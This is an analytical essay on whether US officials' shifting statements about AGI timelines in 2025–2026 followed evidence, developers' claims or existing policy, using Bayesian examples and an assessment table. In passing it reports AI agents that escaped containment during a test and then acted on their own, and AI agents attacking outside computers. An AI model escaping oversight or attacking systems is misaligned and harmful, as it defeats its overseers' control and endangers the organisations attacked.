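Trump signed the renaming order on 29 September, the day he hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. They agreed to a voluntary safety accord, which he called "morally binding". It relies on outside audits and direct reporting to company boards. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, some officials thought this might work because a board that hears of a serious danger and conceals it from investors could break securities law. In their view, the accord therefore had legal consequences although nobody could enforce it directly. Vance praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

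Days later Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton had been a corporate lawyer and a financial regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." The other leaders included Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, and Scott Kupor, who ran the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members.

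The task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, within days of the Pentagon report on AGI that Congress ordered in 2025.

Curi describes disagreement within the administration. Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael and Sacks feared that slowing down or regulating would reduce competition. Kupor argued that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules that had unintended consequences. His argument was the closest the task force's leaders came to a claim about the pace of progress, because rules go out of date quickly only if the technology changes quickly. Kupor used rapid progress as a reason not to regulate, but legislators who expected the same progress could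 easily conclude that regulation was urgent.

RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the task force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the president's science council to study three sets of risks: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The council's co-chair was Sacks, who in August 2025 had mocked people who feared losing control of AI. The council now had to advise the government on how to maintain that control. If it publishes its findings, they could be the first detailed statement of his views on the subject.

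The task force met again in November and discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that used AI. According to IBTimes UK, which cites Reuters, Michael described progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents. The group also looked for ways to protect companies from lawsuits over attacks they disclosed, but it announced no mandatory rules. The agenda was practical and could have made sense whatever the government expected of AGI.

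### October and November: a change of tone

Trump began to sound more cautious. In mid-October he told a rally in Arizona that AI needed watching because it might become too "super", according to Kazakhstan's Kazpravda.kz in *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»*. The report is in Russian, so its wording may not match his exactly. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) adds that he still rejected any international regulation. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in writing.

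Sacks's language changed as well. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and in an episode of *All-In* released four days later he said he was certain they would push for AI legislation. He predicted a federal department that would have to approve every frontier model and would use that power to censor people. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying this would be "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here".

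Fifteen months earlier, Sacks had called AGI overhyped. If he now meant superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and expected it soon enough for the new Congress to abuse it, he had drastically shortened his timeline. But Trump had by then started calling all AI "superintelligence", and Sacks was describing the powers a government might gain from it, so he may have meant only "AI". The new terminology makes officials' statements like this one harder to interpret.

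On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and that "it can't wait until 2027" (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). She evidently thought superintelligence might be close. However, the date she gave is a deadline for Congress, and someone who expected superintelligence in ten years might set the same deadline if they thought laws would take a long time to write.

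On 23 November, Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), relaying Axios, reported that Clayton would run the White House's cyber office until the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, the Pentagon's chief information officer. This gave Clayton temporary control of both the office, which had reportedly been among the most worried, and the task force that was supposed to reconcile it with its opponents.

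### How the claims of August 2025 fared

Sacks and Krishnan made several claims after GPT-5's release that we can now compare with what happened:

| Claim in August 2025 | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading models are close together (Sacks) | Held for models on sale |
| No company is pulling away in a rapid take-off (Sacks) | Held so far, but untested for 2027 and later |
| Models don't set their own objectives (Sacks) | Mostly held |
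| Models need constant prompting and checking (Sacks) | Failed as a general description |
| Predictions of mass job loss are overhyped (Sacks) | Tests of models can't settle this |
| Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" (Krishnan) | True if "imminent" meant within a year, unproven otherwise |

The claim about competition has held up best. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and was three points behind on another index. Google also had strong new models. DeepSeek's V4, released in April, was cheap and efficient but not a frontier model, which fits Sacks's description of open models as offering most of the capability for much less money.

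These comparisons cover only the models that companies release publicly. In April, when Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had become competitive with Anthropic's best public model, Anthropic also had Mythos, which only about 50 companies could use. A comparison of public models would have missed whatever lead Mythos gave Anthropic. A rapid take-off would presumably begin inside a company, with models it kept for its own research, so the similarity of public models is only weak evidence that no take-off has begun.

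The theory of a rapid take-off also came closer to being tested. In August 2025, one could reasonably argue that AI did too little AI research for a take-off to start. The Los Angeles Times reported that by September 2026 leading companies were using their most advanced models to train new ones. Sacks's observation that no company had left the others far behind still held in November. It is still unknown whether AI research will speed up enough for one company to do so.

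Sacks's point about objectives still holds in a narrow sense. The agents that escaped over the summer were pursuing a testing goal that people had set, IBTimes UK notes, but they acted on their own once they got out. Sacks had cited the need for prompting and checking as a reassurance, but it no longer is one, because a model that can work for hours without help can also do harm for that long. Many tasks still need a person to check the result, and METR found in November that models were weaker at work that called for judgment.

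Krishnan's claim depends on what he meant by "imminent". If he meant by August 2026, he was right about the outcome, though few forecasters had expected AGI that soon. If he meant within two or three years, the evidence since then has gone against him. Take someone whose probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 20 to 11 percent after GPT-5, which is odds of 1 to 8. Suppose they thought a model as strong as Mythos was twice as likely in a world where AGI was that close. Their odds would become

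$$\frac{1}{8} \times 2 = \frac{1}{4},$$

which puts them back at 20 percent. The factor of two is only an illustration, but a claim that one good model can undo was never "effectively proven".

The most striking result of the autumn came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz accepted the proof and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Common Dreams still described the claim as unverified that week. If the proof holds, it is far beyond anything GPT-5 could do. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because computers couldn't easily grade them, and Lean removes that difficulty. But the result is then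 another success in work that a computer can check, which makes it weaker evidence about the other work AGI would have to do.

### Whether anyone withdrew a statement

In 2026, no official or former official discussed here publicly took back an earlier claim about AGI. Sacks neither defended nor withdrew the word "overhyped", and Krishnan left the White House without retracting the phrase "effectively proven wrong". The administration moved from a plan that treated AI mainly as an opportunity to an order, an accord and a task force concerned partly with its dangers. It did not give a date for AGI at any point during this shift.

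Trump came closest to contradicting himself. In September he said he had no concerns about the speed of AI progress, and in November he said he wanted to be "very careful" about its bad elements. But he had also urged care during the call in which he repeated the word "hoax", so the two statements differ mostly in emphasis. Both were about danger, and he never said when he expected AI to match people.

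## Evidence, developers' statements or existing policy: what explains the revisions

Few officials revised a date for AGI, and most of the changes were in how they talked about it. Ursula von der Leyen brought a forecast forward by 24 years in May 2025. Sacks and Krishnan dismissed AGI as overhyped or disproven that August. In 2026 the White House began to treat advanced AI as a danger to security. These officials may have been responding to evidence about AI, repeating what developers told them, or defending policies they had already chosen.

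### What to expect if each explanation is true

If officials were following the evidence, they should have changed their views at about the same time as careful forecasters and by similar amounts. They should have expected AGI later when progress disappointed people in 2025, and sooner when stronger models appeared in 2026. An official's party or job shouldn't have mattered much, though officials who understood the technology might have changed their views first.

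Officials who relied on developers would change their tone a few days or weeks after the developers did, and would probably borrow their words. They should also have become alarmed when leading developers did in 2026. We would expect this mostly from officials who met developers often or had no experts of their own.

Officials defending a policy would mention only the news that helped them. They would speak up soon after a convenient event and claim as much as they needed to justify the policy, even if the event showed little. Officials with different policies would draw opposite conclusions from the same model, and few would change their minds when the next model was evidence against their view.

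More than one of these explanations can apply to the same official. Developers run many of the tests that count as evidence, and a government that wants to sell chips abroad may listen most to the companies that make them.

### How far GPT-5 should have moved anyone

Suppose an official began August 2025 with a 30 percent probability of AGI within four years. (All the numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the method.) The official thinks that a launch like GPT-5's, a solid improvement but no great leap, had a 60 percent chance of happening if AGI was that close and a 90 percent chance if it wasn't. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

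$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.18}{0.81} \approx 0.22$$

The official's probability that AGI will arrive within four years falls from 30 to about 22 percent. That is a real change, but an official who sees a 22 percent chance should still prepare for AGI.

The 60 percent figure is fairly high because a company on course for AGI in 2029 could still release a modest, affordable model in 2025. The faulty router and the anger over GPT-4o shouldn't affect the estimate, since a company can botch a launch just as easily whether AGI is four years away or 40.

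A fall to 3 percent, which might justify the words "effectively proven wrong", would take much stronger evidence. We can find out how much stronger by dividing the old odds by the new ones:

$$\frac{0.30 / 0.70}{0.03 / 0.97} \approx 14$$

The launch would have to be about 14 times as likely without early AGI as with it. If its probability without early AGI is still 90 percent, its probability with early AGI can be only about 6.5 percent. The official would therefore have to believe that developers on the way to early AGI almost never release a model as modest as GPT-5. Seven independent launches, each as disappointing as the one in the first calculation, would also be enough.

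But Krishnan may never have been near 30 percent. If he had started at 5 percent, the launch, weighted as in the first calculation, would have lowered his estimate to about 3.4 percent. He could have responded reasonably to GPT-5 and then called imminent AGI disproven, but the launch would have contributed very little to that view because he would have been almost as doubtful in July. The strength of an official's language after an event therefore doesn't show how much the event changed their mind.

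### How far forecasters moved

After GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research published a revised forecast in the organization's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He forecast when AI would be able to do all of the work of AI research and development, a milestone related but not identical to AGI. He put the chance of reaching it by the start of 2029 at about 15 percent, down from about 25 percent at the start of the year. For the start of 2033, he lowered his estimate from about 50 to 45 percent.

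His numbers reveal how strong he thought the evidence was. For 2029,

$$\frac{0.25 / 0.75}{0.15 / 0.85} \approx 1.9,$$

so he treated what he had learned as about 1.9 times likelier if full automation was not coming by then. For 2033 the same calculation gives 1.2. Both are a long way from 14, and both cover everything that had happened since January. When a reader suggested that he was making too much of one model, Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that his update wasn't mostly from GPT-5, which had simply prompted him to write it up.

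At the start of 2025 he had thought that much more reinforcement learning might give models a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. GPT-5's was a little over two. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but without the leap he had considered possible. He now expected them to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI could do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years, and he thought automating the engineering side of AI research would take at least another year after that.

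Greenblatt's forecast could also shorten if horizons grew faster. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 horizons had been doubling about every four months. If that rate had held from August 2025, Greenblatt's four years would shrink to a little under three.

Forecasters as a group also pushed back their expected dates for AGI in 2025. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, January 2026). The expected wait grew from about six and a half years to nearly eight. The two forecasts were made about a year apart, so they don't show how much of the change followed GPT-5.

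Even before the launch, these forecasters were very uncertain. In July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027, for a much easier milestone than AGI. The forecasters gave that milestone a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of December 2025 and a 75 percent chance by May 2030. A delay of several months is small compared with that range of more than four years. The 25 percent chance for 2025 also means that a fair number of people did expect something they would call general AI soon, but it was a weaker system than the one Krishnan presumably had in mind.

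Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, pushed their forecasts later between the spring of 2025 and January 2026. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Guardian article, reported that their group expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Most of the delay was not due to GPT-5, and a good part of it came from a correction to their own model. According to Wiblin, they had originally left out the tendency for improvements to become harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, and including it added one to two years. They shortened their forecasts again in April 2026.

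### Whether officials used the same evidence

Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reviewed why forecasters began in the second half of 2025 to expect AGI later. Many people had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would become equally good at work that a computer can't check. The models improved a great deal at the tasks companies trained them on, but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event.

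The computing power needed for further gains was another reason. Analysts thought that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Going from no thinking time to one minute takes relatively little computing power, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every question 100 minutes. More reinforcement learning also looked likely to need a lot of computing power, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only that its final answer was wrong, not which step caused the mistake. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI, estimated that, for the same computing power, this kind of training might be only a millionth as efficient as learning to predict text.

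Wiblin also pointed out that models didn't learn on the job as new employees do, and that they were more impressive in demonstrations than helpful in most workplaces. Sacks's complaint about constant prompting and checking overlaps with the second point. But Sacks relied mainly on the leading models' similar scores, which Wiblin didn't list among his reasons for expecting AGI later. Sacks also posted three days before METR published its study of code that passed tests but wasn't usable, so he can't have relied on that study, which is the best evidence for his complaint.

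This counts against the idea that Sacks was following the same evidence as forecasters, but not decisively. He was writing a short post about competition, and some of the technical results only became clear in the autumn. His conclusion could also be sensible even if he didn't use the best arguments for it.

By July 2026 Wiblin had brought his expected date forward by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who followed AI closely. Useful software agents had arrived sooner than he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster. Anthropic said AI was significantly speeding up its research, and its Mythos model was about three months ahead of schedule. He also withdrew much of his argument about cost. A later analysis by Redwood Research found that as models took on longer METR tasks, using them still cost around 3 percent as much as paying a person. He still counted AI's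 poor performance at messy, real-world work as a reason to expect AGI later.

Forecasters moved their dates back and then forward again, mostly by a year or two each time. Krishnan's language was much more extreme than any of their changes, but we can't say that he moved further because we have no earlier probability from him. Neither he nor Sacks is on record as moving the other way when the evidence improved. That is also weak evidence about their beliefs, because both men left the White House in 2026 and people rarely announce that an old social media post turned out to be wrong.

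Paul Christiano is a much better example of someone in government following the evidence. Wiblin describes him as probably the only US government employee working on AI governance who had also made major contributions to AI research. In March 2026, writing in a personal capacity, Christiano compared recent progress with his forecasts from 2019 and 2021. He concluded there could be "a relatively fast takeoff starting very soon" and that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends.

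Christiano admitted he was "flying blind" because the numerical indicators that had once made him confident that transformative AI was still some way off no longer did. His comment doesn't repeat the probabilities from his earlier forecasts, so we can't calculate how much his view changed. He also wasn't stating government policy. But his revision fits the evidence explanation, because he compared an earlier forecast with what had happened, gave a reason, and took a position that was awkward for an administration in which others had called AGI overhyped.

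### What developers said, and when

Sacks and Krishnan might instead have been following the people who build AI. Goldman described a retreat from talk of AGI in Silicon Valley over the course of 2025, with Altman as the main example. A fuller list of what he and other developers said makes the retreat look less clear:

- December 2024: Altman said that the term AGI became less useful as the technology got closer, Windows Central reported.
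- January 2025: Altman wrote on his blog, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", and added that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, according to TIME. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes an interview from the same month in which he preferred to place AI on a scale of five levels instead of asking whether it was AGI.
- 20 January: Altman was trying to calm people down after a rumor spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, reported Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*.
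- February and March: Altman wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". Fortune (2025) quoted this next to a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the milestone could come as early as 2026.
- Early June: At a conference held by the software company Snowflake, Altman said that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", according to AI Magazine (2025). He thought it much less important whether someone declared victory in 2026 or 2028 than that progress continued at the same rate, AI Magazine adds.
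- July: Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that superintelligence was "now in sight", according to Milmo and Kerr, in *‘It’s missing something’*, an article for the Guardian.
- The week of GPT-5's launch: Altman called the model a significant step towards AGI but told journalists it was missing "many things quite important", such as the ability to keep learning after its release, Milmo and Kerr reported. In a television interview he called AGI "not a super useful term", according to CNBC (2025).
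- 31 August: Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that he still thought developers were on track to be able to build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026.
- October: Altman announced that OpenAI had an internal goal of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and conceded that it might fail completely, Antena 3 reported.

Altman was already playing down the term AGI before he claimed to know how to build it. In August he repeated an old complaint about the term, which drew more attention because GPT-5 had just disappointed people. He did not say that AGI was further away. He told CNBC that what mattered was "this continuing exponential of model capability", and he still expected AI to make important discoveries in some fields within about two years.

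Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, fits Goldman's story better. In April he predicted AGI within three to five years, and in August he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. But even he was criticizing the fixation, and Goldman doesn't report that he withdrew his prediction.

Amodei and Clark didn't soften their forecasts after the launch. An official who wanted to know what developers expected could therefore have heard "by the end of next year" from Anthropic and a complaint about definitions from OpenAI in the same month.

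### Whether Altman could have influenced Sacks

Altman made his remark about the term AGI at least a day before Sacks posted on Saturday 9 August. CNBC's article of Monday 11 August dated the remark to "last week", and the interview was for *Squawk Box*, which airs on weekdays, so Altman must have made it by Friday 8 August. He listed what GPT-5 lacked no later than the day Sacks posted, and probably earlier, because the Guardian published the list on 9 August and dated it to the same week.

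The next week, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the rollout and commented on overexcited investors, too late to have influenced Sacks's post. The remarks could have influenced Krishnan, who posted sometime between the launch and early September.

The order of events therefore allows Altman to have influenced Sacks, but nothing in the post suggests that he did. In Marginal Revolution's copy, Sacks mentions OpenAI only to praise it for releasing an open-source model. He doesn't refer to Altman's interview, continual learning or the trouble with defining AGI. He twice credits Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor. He quotes Srinivasan's view that "many models from many factions" had converged on similar abilities, which made a single dominant AGI unlikely. He also credits Srinivasan with the idea that AI is "middle-to-middle" because people have to supply the instructions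 and check the results. Sacks's two most important arguments came from a fellow investor, or at least agreed with one, and Altman had made neither that week.

Officials had reason to distrust developers both when they promoted AGI and when they dismissed it. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CNBC that AGI was a distraction promoted by people who had to keep raising "astonishing amounts of funding". Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman was dismissing the term to avoid regulation. Both could be right, since a company may want investors to think AGI is close and regulators to think the word is meaningless. The term also affected OpenAI's business, because its contract with Microsoft would limit Microsoft's access to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft was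 reportedly trying to have that clause removed.

Developers became much more worried in 2026, which provides a second test of whether officials follow them. Wiblin reported that by early July more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. He added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted the world to be able to coordinate a pause if one became necessary.

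In September, after some developers had called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed the fear of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, and Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were frightened. If Trump and Sacks had just believed the developers, they would have become more worried. Several members of Congress proposed strict laws that autumn, but some of them had been worried for years, and they were also reacting to real attacks by AI agents.

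The clearest case of an official who relied on developers is von der Leyen, whose forecast the Commission traced partly to three technology executives. The nearest date the House committee on China heard also came from a developer, Anthropic's Clark. Officials who took a later date from the industry are harder to find.

### Policies that came before GPT-5

Mowshowitz argued soon after the launch that GPT-5 couldn't have caused the White House's policy of selling American chips and models around the world, because the policy already existed. The dates support him. In May 2025, Trump agreed to supply advanced American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In July, he signaled that he would probably let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, and the White House published an Action Plan built around exports and adoption. On 11 August, four days after GPT-5's release, Trump confirmed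 that the government would approve the H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

Only the last of these steps came after GPT-5's launch, and Trump had all but announced it a month earlier. GPT-5 therefore does not help explain why the administration wanted market share.

The history of the H20 shows that the policy was less settled than Mowshowitz's argument might suggest. Nvidia designed the chip to be slow enough to comply with American export rules. CNBC reports that the company was on course to sell more than $8 billion worth in one quarter before the administration began to require a license in April. Trump signaled his change of direction after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited the White House. Officials tightened the rules and loosened them again within about three months, both before GPT-5 came out.

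The emphasis on market share may have come partly from industry. In May 2025 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing that the "number one factor" in the race with China was whose technology the rest of the world adopted, according to Milmo and Kerr. Krishnan made much the same argument four months later. He may have reached it independently, and Microsoft and the White House could easily want the same thing for different reasons. But if companies helped to form existing policy, it is difficult to separate their influence from the policy's.

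Mowshowitz's argument explains the policy better than it explains what officials believed. Krishnan made his claim about the evidence after GPT-5 launched, so the model could have affected that claim even though it had no effect on the Gulf deals. Officials' beliefs could also have shaped the policy, rather than the reverse. If Sacks already doubted in the spring that AGI was near, he had a good reason to favor winning customers over guarding the best chips. He gave no date for AGI in May, so we don't know whether he had that doubt.

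### Whether GPT-5 reinforced the policy

An event can also strengthen a policy that predates it. A poor reception for GPT-5 could have made Sacks and Krishnan more confident, helped them win arguments against more worried colleagues, or made the policy harder to reverse later.

Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-5 was only the latest talking point and changed nothing, but in the same essay warned that the false impression left by its launch could lead the government to ignore AGI. Both claims can be true only if the launch did not affect decisions officials had already made but might affect later ones.

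To show that GPT-5's launch influenced officials' decisions, we would need to know what they would have done after a more impressive launch. A memo that cited GPT-5 to defeat a proposal for stricter controls would be good evidence, as would an official's account of having hesitated until the launch in August. No such memo or account is public.

The officials' own posts are less informative than they seem, because people with a policy to promote would have been likely to write them anyway. Suppose we start with a 30 percent chance that GPT-5 changed a particular official's mind. Suppose also that an official whose mind had changed would dismiss AGI in public 80 percent of the time, and that one who had held the same opinion all along would do it 60 percent of the time, because the launch was such a good opportunity. (These numbers are again only an illustration.) After reading the post, we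 should put the chance that the official changed his mind at

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.60} \approx 0.36.$$

The post raised our estimate by only six points. A statement that made the official's policy harder to defend would be much stronger evidence, since few people would make one without a good reason.

The White House had promised light regulation, but it acted against that preference several times in 2026. It set up a system for examining frontier models before their release, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for weeks. The ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computers explains these actions better than existing policy does. Officials didn't have to rely on Anthropic's claims about that ability, because the White House was using the model itself. The administration seems to have responded to evidence about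 what AI could do to banks and power companies without changing how it talked about AGI.

Officials who wanted stricter rules kept to their positions just as consistently. GPT-5 had no visible effect on Hawley and Blumenthal's campaign for regulation, and Buchanan took R1 as a reason to keep the chip controls he already supported. They may all have been right about the policy. But if we explain Sacks's reaction to GPT-5 by the policy he already supported, we should be willing to explain their reactions the same way.

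### How well the explanations fit each official

The table covers specific statements and actions because the same person may have had different reasons at different times. A good fit means the explanation matches the timing and content of what the official said or did, but it doesn't prove that the explanation was the cause.

| | Evidence | Developers' statements | Existing policy | What the record can't decide |
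|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, forecast for 2026 (May 2025) | Weak fit, though the Commission also cited scientific literature | Good fit: it named three executives | Partial fit: she wanted a more flexible budget | Whether she believed the date or just found it useful |
| Sacks, "overhyped" (August 2025) | Partial fit: the models' scores were close, but that says little about dates | Weak fit: Altman spoke first, but Sacks didn't cite him | Good fit: he had signed the Action Plan in July | What he thought about AGI before the summer |
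| Krishnan, "effectively proven wrong" (August 2025) | Poor fit unless he already thought early AGI very unlikely | Possible: his post may have followed all of Altman's August remarks | Good fit: he wanted American companies to win market share | His earlier probability, and what he thought had disproven the idea |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, bill on superintelligence (September 2025) | No visible response to GPT-5 | No clear sign | Good fit: they had proposed licensing in 2023 | Whether they privately expected AGI later than before |
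| Christiano, one to four years (March 2026) | Good fit: he compared progress with his old forecasts | No clear sign | Poor fit: he wrote in a personal capacity | How much his probabilities changed |
| White House, tests of frontier models (June 2026) | Good fit for cybersecurity, unclear for AGI | Partial fit: Anthropic warned about Mythos, but officials also used it | Poor fit: it had promised light regulation | Whether officials also came to expect AGI sooner |
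| Trump, "hoax" (September 2026) | Weak fit: AI agents had just attacked outside computers | Poor fit: some developers were calling for a slowdown | Good fit: he opposed limits on AI | When he expects AGI, if he has a view |
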